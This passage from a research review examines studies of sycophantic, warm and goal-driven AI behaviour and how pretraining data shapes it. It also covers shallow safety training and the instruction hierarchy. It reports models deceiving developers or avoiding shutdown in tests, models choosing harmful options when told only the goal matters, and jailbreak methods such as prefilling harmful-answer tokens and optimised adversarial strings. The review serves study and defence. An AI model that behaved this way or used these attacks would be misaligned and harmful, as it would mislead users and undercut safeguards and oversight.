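The paper reports no refusal rates for models under the warm system prompt. The prompt affected accuracy less than fine-tuning did, so a large fall in refusals would be surprising. But the two methods work differently, and only the fine-tuning data included example refusals, which were added so that the models wouldn't unlearn them.

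AdvBench also contains only blunt requests. A warm model could refuse them all and still encourage a user whose plan becomes dangerous gradually. Warm models agreed with false beliefs more often, which fits that possibility. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models too often affirmed users who asked for personal advice.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions did change in some models. On 14,000 prompts based on medical questions, the larger Llama used phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI" in 633 replies before warmth training and 50 after it. The smaller Llama went from 708 to 56. Such replies became slightly more common in Qwen and Mistral Small. The counts come from a search for set phrases, so some warm models may have declined in friendlier words that the search missed. The preprint contains these counts but doesn't investigate the cause.

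### An instruction to put accuracy first

The models in the warmth study date from 2024. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. They compared a baseline system prompt with one with an instruction to prioritise accuracy. This instruction pushes the model away from pleasing the user, the opposite of the change in the warmth study.

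The test has 500 scenarios. In each, another language model plays the user and sends five messages, adapting them to the assistant's replies. In one example, an analyst anxious about a performance review keeps pressing the assistant to justify manipulated test data. An automated judge scores the whole conversation. The test measures sycophancy in 390 scenarios, which here includes giving in to pressure without new evidence, giving undeserved praise, and helping with actions the facts don't support. The other 110 measure whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and leaves the user's decisions to the user.

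With the baseline prompt, the models failed between 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. The accuracy prompt lowered the failure rate of all eight models. The rate fell least for GPT-6 Astra, from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent, and most for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. Kimi K3 had the highest failure rate under the accuracy prompt, at 22.3 per cent.

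The same prompt made the models worse at responding to feelings. Failures rose in all eight, and the rise was statistically significant in these five:

| Model | Failures on feelings, baseline prompt | Failures on feelings, accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

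About half of these failures under the accuracy prompt were severe, such as a reply the model could have written with no user present. Pulipaka and colleagues call this the paternalism trap. It matters for guardrails because a distressed user may need both a firm answer and a sign that the assistant has noticed their distress. A shorter accuracy prompt, tried on 200 scenarios, also raised these failures in three of four models, so the effect doesn't depend on one prompt's wording.

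They then wrote a third prompt that kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but included instructions to show proportionate warmth and pay attention to what the user had disclosed. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more from the baseline on the four models they tried. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, the rate fell from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent. Failures on feelings stayed at or below the baseline, occurring in no more than 2 of 110 scenarios.

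Sycophancy was 5 to 18 points higher with this warmer prompt than with the accuracy prompt. This comparison is the closest thing here to a test of an affirming instruction on current models, but the two prompts differ in several lines, so warmth may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also tuned the warmer prompt against the judge's rules, which probably makes its results look better than they otherwise would. Still, an operator who wants a friendly chatbot could avoid much of the sycophancy by saying in the same prompt what friendliness must not override.

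Of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited, 94 per cent appeared after the assistant's first reply, so tests that stop after one reply would miss most of them. But longer conversations make the comparison less controlled, because once the simulated user reacts to the first reply, the two versions of the model no longer receive the same messages. The measured effect therefore includes both the instruction's direct effect and its indirect effect through the user's responses.

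The researchers made two candidate scenarios for each combination of rule, subject and severity. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested, failed only one of them, they kept that one. This makes the scenarios harder than a random sample, so the failure rates aren't estimates of how often these models are sycophantic in everyday use. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because the researchers tested both prompts on the same scenarios, and rerunning three of the models changed the rates by far less than changing the prompt did.

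### Cues in the user's message

An instruction to match the user's tone can have little effect until the user shows one. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) varied that tone in *SyPS*. They took statements with unsupported assumptions, requests for advice, and posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They wrote each in eight ways and gave the versions to nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One version was neutral, while others added that the user was certain, upset or in need of reassurance, or asked the model to judge independently.

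All of these lines, including the request for independent judgement, were in the user's voice, and Huang and colleagues describe no system prompt. Their results therefore measure how models react to users and are only indirect evidence of what an operator's instruction would do.

To measure sensitivity, they label each reply 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, then average the difference over all pairs of wordings. Eight wordings make 28 pairs. If k of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that item is

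k(8 − k) / 28

If one of the eight replies differs from the rest, 7 of the 28 pairs of replies disagree, which gives a score of 0.25. An even split gives the maximum, 0.57. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on the unsupported statements, close to the score it would get if one of the eight wordings changed its answer every time. The score measures instability, not harm, so a model that always flatters the user and one that never does both score 0.

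In a check on part of the data, asking models for reassurance raised their agreement with unsupported statements by 22 points and made them 15 points more likely to side with someone the community had judged to be in the wrong. Asking for independent judgement lowered these rates by 20 and 4 points, respectively. The effects stayed in the same direction when the researchers reworded the requests.

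Saying that the user was upset had much less effect. It raised support for people in the wrong by about 5 points, and its effect on the unsupported statements was close to zero and changed direction when the wording changed. In the warmth study, sadness alone also made almost no difference to the original versions of Llama 70B and Qwen, and led to more factual errors only after warmth training. Emotion may therefore be harmful mainly when combined with something that makes the model respond to it. Neither study was designed to test this, and SyPS measures agreement with opinions, while the warmth study measures factual errors.

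### An instruction that only the goal matters

A much blunter instruction can have a much larger effect. In *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a model plays a manager who has to choose between two options. One meets a business goal but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries among farm workers, and the other is safe but performs worse. The benchmark has 1,428 such scenarios, plus 1,012 in which the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects. The second set is meant to identify models that avoid harm of any kind without weighing it.

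The system prompt contained the goal and the scenario, and the user message contained the two options. In one experiment, the researchers added the line "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters." The paper's main text doesn't specify whether they put this line in the system prompt or the user message, so the result can't show how much authority a model gives an operator specifically.

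The table shows how often some of the models chose the safe option. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the factor by which the line multiplied the odds of not choosing it.

| Model | Safe choice without the line | Safe choice with the line | Change in the odds of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 0.7% | × 180 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.5% | 1.1% | × 23 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 9.5% | × 7.5 |
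| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 89.6% | × 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87.5% | 76.4% | × 2.2 |

The factor of 180 is imprecise because Gemini chose the safe option only about ten times with the line added. But the same ten words affected different models very differently, so an operator can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect on every model. The two models that chose the safe option most often without the line were also the least affected by it. Simhi and colleagues tested the models in August and September 2025, and newer models may react differently.

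The models seem to fail despite being able to recognise harm. When the researchers asked them which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant the option that met the goal and 4 meant neither, all of them averaged below 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.5, a clearer judgement than the human average of 2.1. This looks like the failure in which a model recognises harm and goes ahead anyway, but the researchers asked about harm separately from the decision. A model that can identify the harmful option when asked may have given the harm less weight while pursuing a goal.

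Taken literally, "nothing else matters" tells the model to disregard the harm, while "be affirming" leaves it free to object. The results stayed consistent under ordinary rewording of the scenarios, which suggests that the meaning of the added line caused the change. ManagerBench is therefore evidence that one line can override a safety preference, but it doesn't show that a mild line can.

### From false beliefs to harmful content

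None of these experiments measures how often a model produces violent, hateful or dangerous content after an affirming instruction. The warmth study counts wrong answers, FIGS counts unjustified concessions, SyPS counts agreement, and ManagerBench counts choices between two options in an imaginary company. A model that tells a sad user that the Earth is flat has made an error under social pressure, but to give that user instructions for self-harm, it would also have to overcome its refusal training. The fine-tuned models' results on AdvBench suggest that a model can become less accurate and still refuse harmful requests.

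Counting false statements may also miss some of the harm. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that a reply can be sycophantic without containing anything false, such as by praising a bad plan or leaving out an objection. They propose three conditions: the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and the move weakens the reply's accuracy or independent judgement. By that definition, warmth alone is harmless. Their support so far is a pilot in which people labelled 48 items. Still, the definition describes the likely failure of an app like Wren's better than a quiz does, because Wren could help a user plan a dangerous offering without making an incorrect claim about mythology.

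The users in these tests were also simulated. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote five sentences for each mood or relationship and attached them to quiz questions. They acknowledge that real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message, in which case the test would overstate the risk. The test could also understate the risk, because people may disclose far more to a companion app over weeks than a simulated user does in five messages.

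Automated judges scored most of the replies, and their mistakes matter most when they depend on tone. Errors from scoring every reply too harshly largely cancel out when two versions of a prompt are compared, but a judge that mistakes friendliness for agreement will make warm prompts appear to cause sycophancy even when they don't. In the warmth study, GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with two human raters 90 and 86 per cent of the time on a sample from both warm and original models. In FIGS, the judge's agreement with human labels on a held-out set was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for feelings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The people who labelled a separate validation set agreed with each other at about 0.6, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

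Because these experiments keep the model's training fixed, they also can't show where it learned to give in. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could learn from human conversation that warm language goes with agreement. Or the people who rated replies during post-training may have preferred warmth to correctness when they had to choose. Either source would produce the same result under a warm system prompt, so telling them apart requires changing what the model is trained on.

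## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can test how a body of text affects a model's behaviour by training two models from scratch on collections that differ only in that text. The expense limits what they can learn this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Their budget allowed only one run per mixture of text, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

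### Toxic continuations of harmless openings

*RealToxicityPrompts*, an early study by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), tested models that had already been trained. It cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves to five pretrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. For each opening, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, estimated the probability that a text was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. A text counted as toxic if that probability was 0.5 or more.

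Depending on the model, between 44 and 60 per cent of the harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The figure for GPT-3 was 50 per cent, which a 2.7 per cent chance per continuation would produce if every harmless opening carried the same risk. The risk varied, though, and openings that ended just after a quotation mark were among those that led every model to produce toxic text.

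CTRL, one of the five models, begins each text with a code for the kind of source it should imitate, which works somewhat like a one-word system prompt. Given only a code, it wrote noticeably less toxic text with the one for Wikipedia than with the one for general web pages. When it also had a harmless half-sentence to continue, the gap nearly closed, and toxic text appeared for 44 per cent of openings with the Wikipedia code and 50 per cent with the web code.

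Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training text. The classifier rated 4.3 per cent of its roughly 8 million documents as toxic. OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep offensive forums out, but at least 40,000 of the documents were pages shared on a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 came from a banned white-nationalist forum.

To test whether toxic text in the pretraining data causes toxic continuations, researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 more documents. The share of harmless openings that led to toxic text fell from 48 to 23 per cent when the added documents were non-toxic, and rose to 77 per cent when they were toxic. The training text therefore affects the rate, but further training on non-toxic text didn't erase what the model had already learned. The exact rates depend on a classifier that tends to overrate the toxicity of text mentioning minorities.

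### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the text before training began, to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with questions that experts had written as a safer stand-in. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the main collection. A milder version sent suspect documents from the last stage's training data to a classifier, which let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

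The filtered models scored no better than chance when the test required them to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when the test showed all the options together, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues. For example, always picking the longest answer in the original set of questions would score 46 per cent. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

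The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

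The filter had a different weakness in that it did not stop models from using harmful information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included that abstract. An operator who pastes reference documents into a system prompt, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore supply the information that the filter removed. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both the abstract and further training. The researchers point out that anyone with a search engine could find such material without the model, which limits the extra danger.

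### Removing, adding and rewriting hateful text

Filtering out toxic text has had less consistent results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this loss matters later. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25 per cent of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including prompting them to give respectful, unbiased output.

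The table compares the clean model with the one trained on text that was 10 per cent 4chan. Scores are average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on two sets of openings, one from RealToxicityPrompts and one from ToxiGen, a collection about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
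| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The same request for respect lowered its ToxiGen score by about 20 points, compared with 9 for the clean model. On the other set, the clean model's score fell by a fraction of a point at most, while the 4chan model's fell by more. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which gives later training a definite target to suppress.

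A model that responds more strongly to a request for respect might also respond more strongly to a request for cruelty, but the experiments didn't test this. Without steering, strings designed to defeat safeguards worked in 82 per cent of cases on the model trained with 4chan text and 80 per cent on the model trained without it. The benefit of toxic text shrank when it made up much more than 10 per cent of the pretraining text, and nobody knows what the best share would be for a large commercial model.

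*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) keeps harmful text in the pretraining data but alters it. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and a language model rewrote moderately unsafe text to add explanations and context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a parent's conversation with a child about racism. The researchers turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into articles about why the request was wrong.

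The researchers used models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same safety training after pretraining. Because even harmless training can weaken refusals, they then trained the models further on school maths problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
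| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Removing all unsafe text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model hadn't learned to handle such material. But the safest subset also covers fewer subjects, so a general loss of ability could have contributed. The gains from rewriting may be partly due to Llama 3.1 8B, the safety-trained model that did the rewriting, since the smaller model may have picked up its manner as well as the explanations.

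In the complete method, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model later wrote a reply, a search procedure discarded continuations that made the tag likely. This reduced the success rate to 8.4 per cent. Adding the tags only in later training left the rate at about 30 per cent.

These differences depend on the maths training. The paper says that all the models' failure rates were near zero before it, but also that it nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put that model's earlier rate closer to 10 per cent. Either way, a company that tested the assistants only before the maths training would have seen much less difference between them.

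Li and colleagues tried a simpler label, a sentence at the start of each training text that marked it as toxic or non-toxic. Starting a prompt with the non-toxic label then lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.0, compared with 32.1 for the clean model when it was given an ordinary request to be respectful. The label made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts. A prompt can therefore gain influence because its exact words accompanied a certain kind of text in training, though the gain may not carry over to other test prompts.

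### Why facts and attitudes respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their filter worked because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A laboratory procedure, for example, consists of particular materials, quantities and steps. If none of the remaining documents contain these details, a model can't recite them, and its fluency in English doesn't help it guess them.

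A model's ability to write contemptuously doesn't depend on a few documents in the same way. It can learn the vocabulary from dictionaries, the rhythm of an insult from film reviews, and how hostile people behave from novels and court reports. A prompt that sets a hostile scene can lead the model to combine these, even if its training data contained no racist forums. Removing such forums makes hostile output less likely by default, but it may also remove examples that later training could use to teach the model what to avoid.

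On this view, filtering can work for dangerous facts but fall short for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues found some support when they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by further training, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers still worked on them. But O'Brien and colleagues present the distinction as speculation. No experiment here removed both kinds of text from the same model and compared the results, and the studies differ in model size, training and tests.

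Many harmful replies require both knowledge and a willingness to go along with the user. To encourage a user who plans a dangerous offering, the model playing Wren, the folklore companion, needs little more than everyday knowledge and that willingness. Filtering specialist facts out of the pretraining text would hardly affect that reply, though it could affect the reply to a user who wanted technical instructions for a weapon.

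### Text about AI, combined with different system prompts

An assistant's attitudes might also come from what people write about AI. Tice and colleagues tested this with four pretraining mixtures. The first was ordinary web text. The second was web text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and about 9 per cent of the collection overall. The third and fourth were ordinary web text with about 1 per cent of artificial documents added. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one mixture and well in the other.

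The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers based the artificial documents on 2,671 of these questions. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect would extend to questions the documents weren't based on.

Immediately after pretraining, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on the first set. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent, adding documents about bad AI raised it to 51, and adding documents about good AI lowered it to 9. On the textbook questions, the documents about good AI lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while those about bad AI made no difference.

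All four models then went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. The researchers tested each model with no system prompt and with three short ones: "You are an AI assistant", a version that added "helpful", and a version that added "helpful, honest, and harmless". The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the first set.

| Pretraining text | No system prompt | AI assistant | Helpful | Helpful, honest, harmless |
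| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 34.9% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 26.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| Good-AI documents added | 13.2% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 9.3% |

The pretraining text mattered more than the prompt. The good documents made a difference of 24 points under the longest prompt, while changing the prompt moved no model by more than 8 points.

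The results also allow a rough check of the theory that an instruction multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by the same factor whatever the model's starting odds. Compared with "You are an AI assistant", the prompt with all three virtues multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by 0.72 in three of the models and by 0.84 in the model whose pretraining text contained little about AI. On the textbook questions, the factors were almost the same, at 0.72 for the first three models and 0.87 for the fourth. These results fit the theory well, though such close agreement is partly luck, since many of the rates have standard errors of 1 or 2 points.

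More surprisingly, the plainest prompt, which told the model that it was an AI assistant, raised the ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the first set and by almost 10 on the textbook questions, from 29.2 to 38.8 per cent. In the model trained on little text about AI, the same prompt changed the rate by about 1 point or less. This difference suggests that a neutral line in a system prompt may bring out what a model learned about AI in training, but two other results do not fit that explanation. The model with the bad documents was trained on the same web text as the ordinary model and showed no rise, and in Llama 2 7B, tested for comparison, the same line lowered the rate from 44.1 to 29.6 per cent.

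The format of the test could explain part of the rise. A model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The ordinary model favoured one position most strongly, which pulls its score towards 50 per cent whatever it has learned about AI. But position can't explain everything, because a model that saw the bad documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time before post-training.

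Timing also changed the result after post-training. The final assistant was less misaligned than the ordinary model when bad documents were spread throughout pretraining (26.9 per cent with no system prompt), but more misaligned when they were added only near the end (about 45 per cent). Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that early bad examples may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as with the 4chan posts.

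The good documents closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their success. Stories about kind and steadfast AI companions worked much less well. The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more broadly.

None of the three prompts instructed the model to be warm or agreeable, and the one in the 4chan experiment instructed it to show restraint. These two studies show that training text and system prompts can be varied together, but they don't show how the training text would change the effect of an instruction to affirm the user.

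### Tracing a reply to its source

Retraining a commercial model for every suspicious reply would be far too expensive. It is cheaper to search the training text for the reply's words. Maini and colleagues measured how common harmful phrases were in their data using Infini-gram, an index that quickly counts exact phrases in a huge collection of text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in its training text and links to the source documents. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training text is public.

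Influence functions estimate something closer to cause. They approximate how the probability of a reply y to a prompt c would change if the training collection contained one more copy of a document z:

change in log p(y | c) ≈ (1/N) × ∇log p(y | c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

N is the number of training documents. Each ∇ lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the reply or the document. H describes the curvature of the average training error as the parameters change. The estimate is large when the changes that make the document more likely also make the reply more likely, even if the document and the reply share no phrases.

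For a model with billions of parameters, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has converged to a minimum, and it ignores the order of the documents. Order can matter, since the effect of the bad-AI documents in the experiments depended on when they appeared in training.

A close match in wording is even weaker evidence that a document influenced a reply. If 500 pages contain the same passage, a search will find all of them, but removing any one would barely change the model. The match may also be a stock phrase that the model could have assembled from other text. And a document can affect a reply without resembling it, for example by teaching the model how a certain kind of character speaks.

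Tice and colleagues' experiment includes a case in which the similarity between an assistant's output and its training text would mislead someone looking for the cause. Their collection contained an average of 2,780 documents per question in which an AI took the misaligned action. When these documents were spread throughout pretraining, the finished assistant chose that action less often than one trained without them. If the assistant did choose that action, a search of its training text would find many similar stories, and it would be natural to blame them. Outsiders can't run this search for ChatGPT's replies about a ritual offering, because OpenAI hasn't released the training text.

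## Experiments on safety training and on whose instructions a model obeys

Safety training is meant to suppress the harmful text a model has learned, but in at least some models it mainly changes the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, with their pretrained versions.

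### The first few words of a refusal

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and got a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. They showed the chat model and the pretrained model the same request and the same answer, one token at a time, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

Dₖ = KL(p_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_pretrained(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

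Here x is the request, the y's are the tokens of the harmful answer, and KL is the divergence measure that developers also use as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

Refusals also tend to begin with a few set phrases. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable". A pretrained model is already unlikely to continue such phrases with a list of instructions. Forcing the pretrained models to begin with a refusal eliminated most of their harmful replies without any safety training.

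| Forced opening | Harmful replies, pretrained Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies, pretrained Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Safety training can therefore make a harmful reply rare just by making its first harmful token unlikely. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this works even if the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same. Qi and colleagues point out that neither main stage of post-training discourages this. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practise recovering from.

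The reward formula in the theory section gives a similar result. If every reply with a certain harmful opening gets the same low reward, the penalty cancels out once that opening is in place, so the rest of the reply has the same probabilities as under the reference model.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how models learn. In a training example, the tokens that the model predicted badly change its parameters most. Once a refusal has begun, a pretrained model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens change the parameters little. The paper proves that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).

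Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The average rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. They accept that their measurements support a weaker version of the idea but do not verify the theorem's assumption.

### Training a model to recover

Anyone who can control the first words of a reply can exploit the shortcut. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0 per cent.

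The researchers then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model had to refuse immediately. The other half, it received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to break off and refuse. The resulting text is barely coherent, so neither human writers nor the model would normally have produced it. To keep the model useful, they also mixed in ordinary requests with its original answers.

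| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing how the program picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After the training, the model's predictions differed more from the pretrained model's at later positions, so the training seems to have worked as intended. On ordinary requests, the share of its answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Optimised strings still succeeded, but about half as often as before.

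An operator can also undo shallow safety training by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model to summarise conversations, a harmless task, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When they penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens more heavily than changes for later tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate hardly changed in either case.

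An instruction to be affirming might expose the same weakness in ordinary conversations. It makes a model more likely to open with sympathy or praise than with "I cannot", and if safety training acts mainly on the opening, the model may stay agreeable for the rest of the response. Qi and colleagues didn't test this. The fine-tuned warm models described earlier still refused blunt requests, so a friendly manner doesn't by itself remove refusals. The danger seems greater when a request is indirect and doesn't prompt a refusal in the first place.

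### Newer models and deeper training

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues, whose models date from 2023 and early 2024. Its own measurements are of a defence in which the model assesses a request before committing to an answer. With this defence, the effect of safety training is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

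Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives them a similar chance to reconsider. The first words a user sees from these models are not the first words they produced, so Qi and colleagues' measurements may not apply to them. A model could also reason badly, for instance by accepting the user's account of a dangerous plan without question.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with a standard method on three models. Both methods suppressed harmful text deep into a reply, but the staged method did so much more strongly. The paper's measure of this suppression averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

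A model's internal activity may also continue to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones after the model has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes clearer as a reply gets longer. It is strong only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and weak in the words of the reply. Inserting the marker again partway through the reply exposes the signal, which a system can use to restore a refusal.

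Deeper refusals may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply could turn harmful even after a long, proper refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever the most recent words began. They propose training the model to recover at any point in a reply.

### Ranking instructions by source

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests no matter who makes them, while the instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) argued that many attacks on OpenAI's models worked because the models gave an operator's instructions no more weight than those of a user or a web page. It ranks the operator's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as search engines.

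The researchers built one set of training examples in which the instructions were compatible. For example, they had a language model split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into its parts, then placed the parts at different levels. They trained a model to respond with the poem that the complete request would have produced.

To create training examples of conflicting instructions, the researchers had a language model write system prompts containing rules, such as never to give legal advice, and user messages meant to get around those rules. They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if no sensible answer was possible without that instruction.

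Wallace and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on these examples with one trained without them. Training on the examples improved resistance to attack on every main test, by up to 63 per cent. It also improved resistance by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well than training on examples. However, the model trained on the examples accepted fewer harmless messages in two tests, including one with innocent requests that looked like attacks.

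### When the operator is careless

The better a model follows its operator, the more faithfully it may carry out a badly written prompt. Wallace and colleagues designed their method to protect operators from users and outside text, so its examples treat the operator's prompt as the standard. In two of their published examples, a budgeting assistant is told to be friendly and non-judgmental, and a hobby assistant is told to encourage exploration. The model learns to follow these prompts, and any instruction it has to ignore comes from the user.

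The ranking also can't help when the operator and the user agree and both are wrong. If a user asks Wren, the folklore companion, to support a dangerous plan, the request fits the operator's instruction to affirm the user's interests. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction "aligned" when it fits the goals of a higher-ranked one, and in their scheme the model should follow it.

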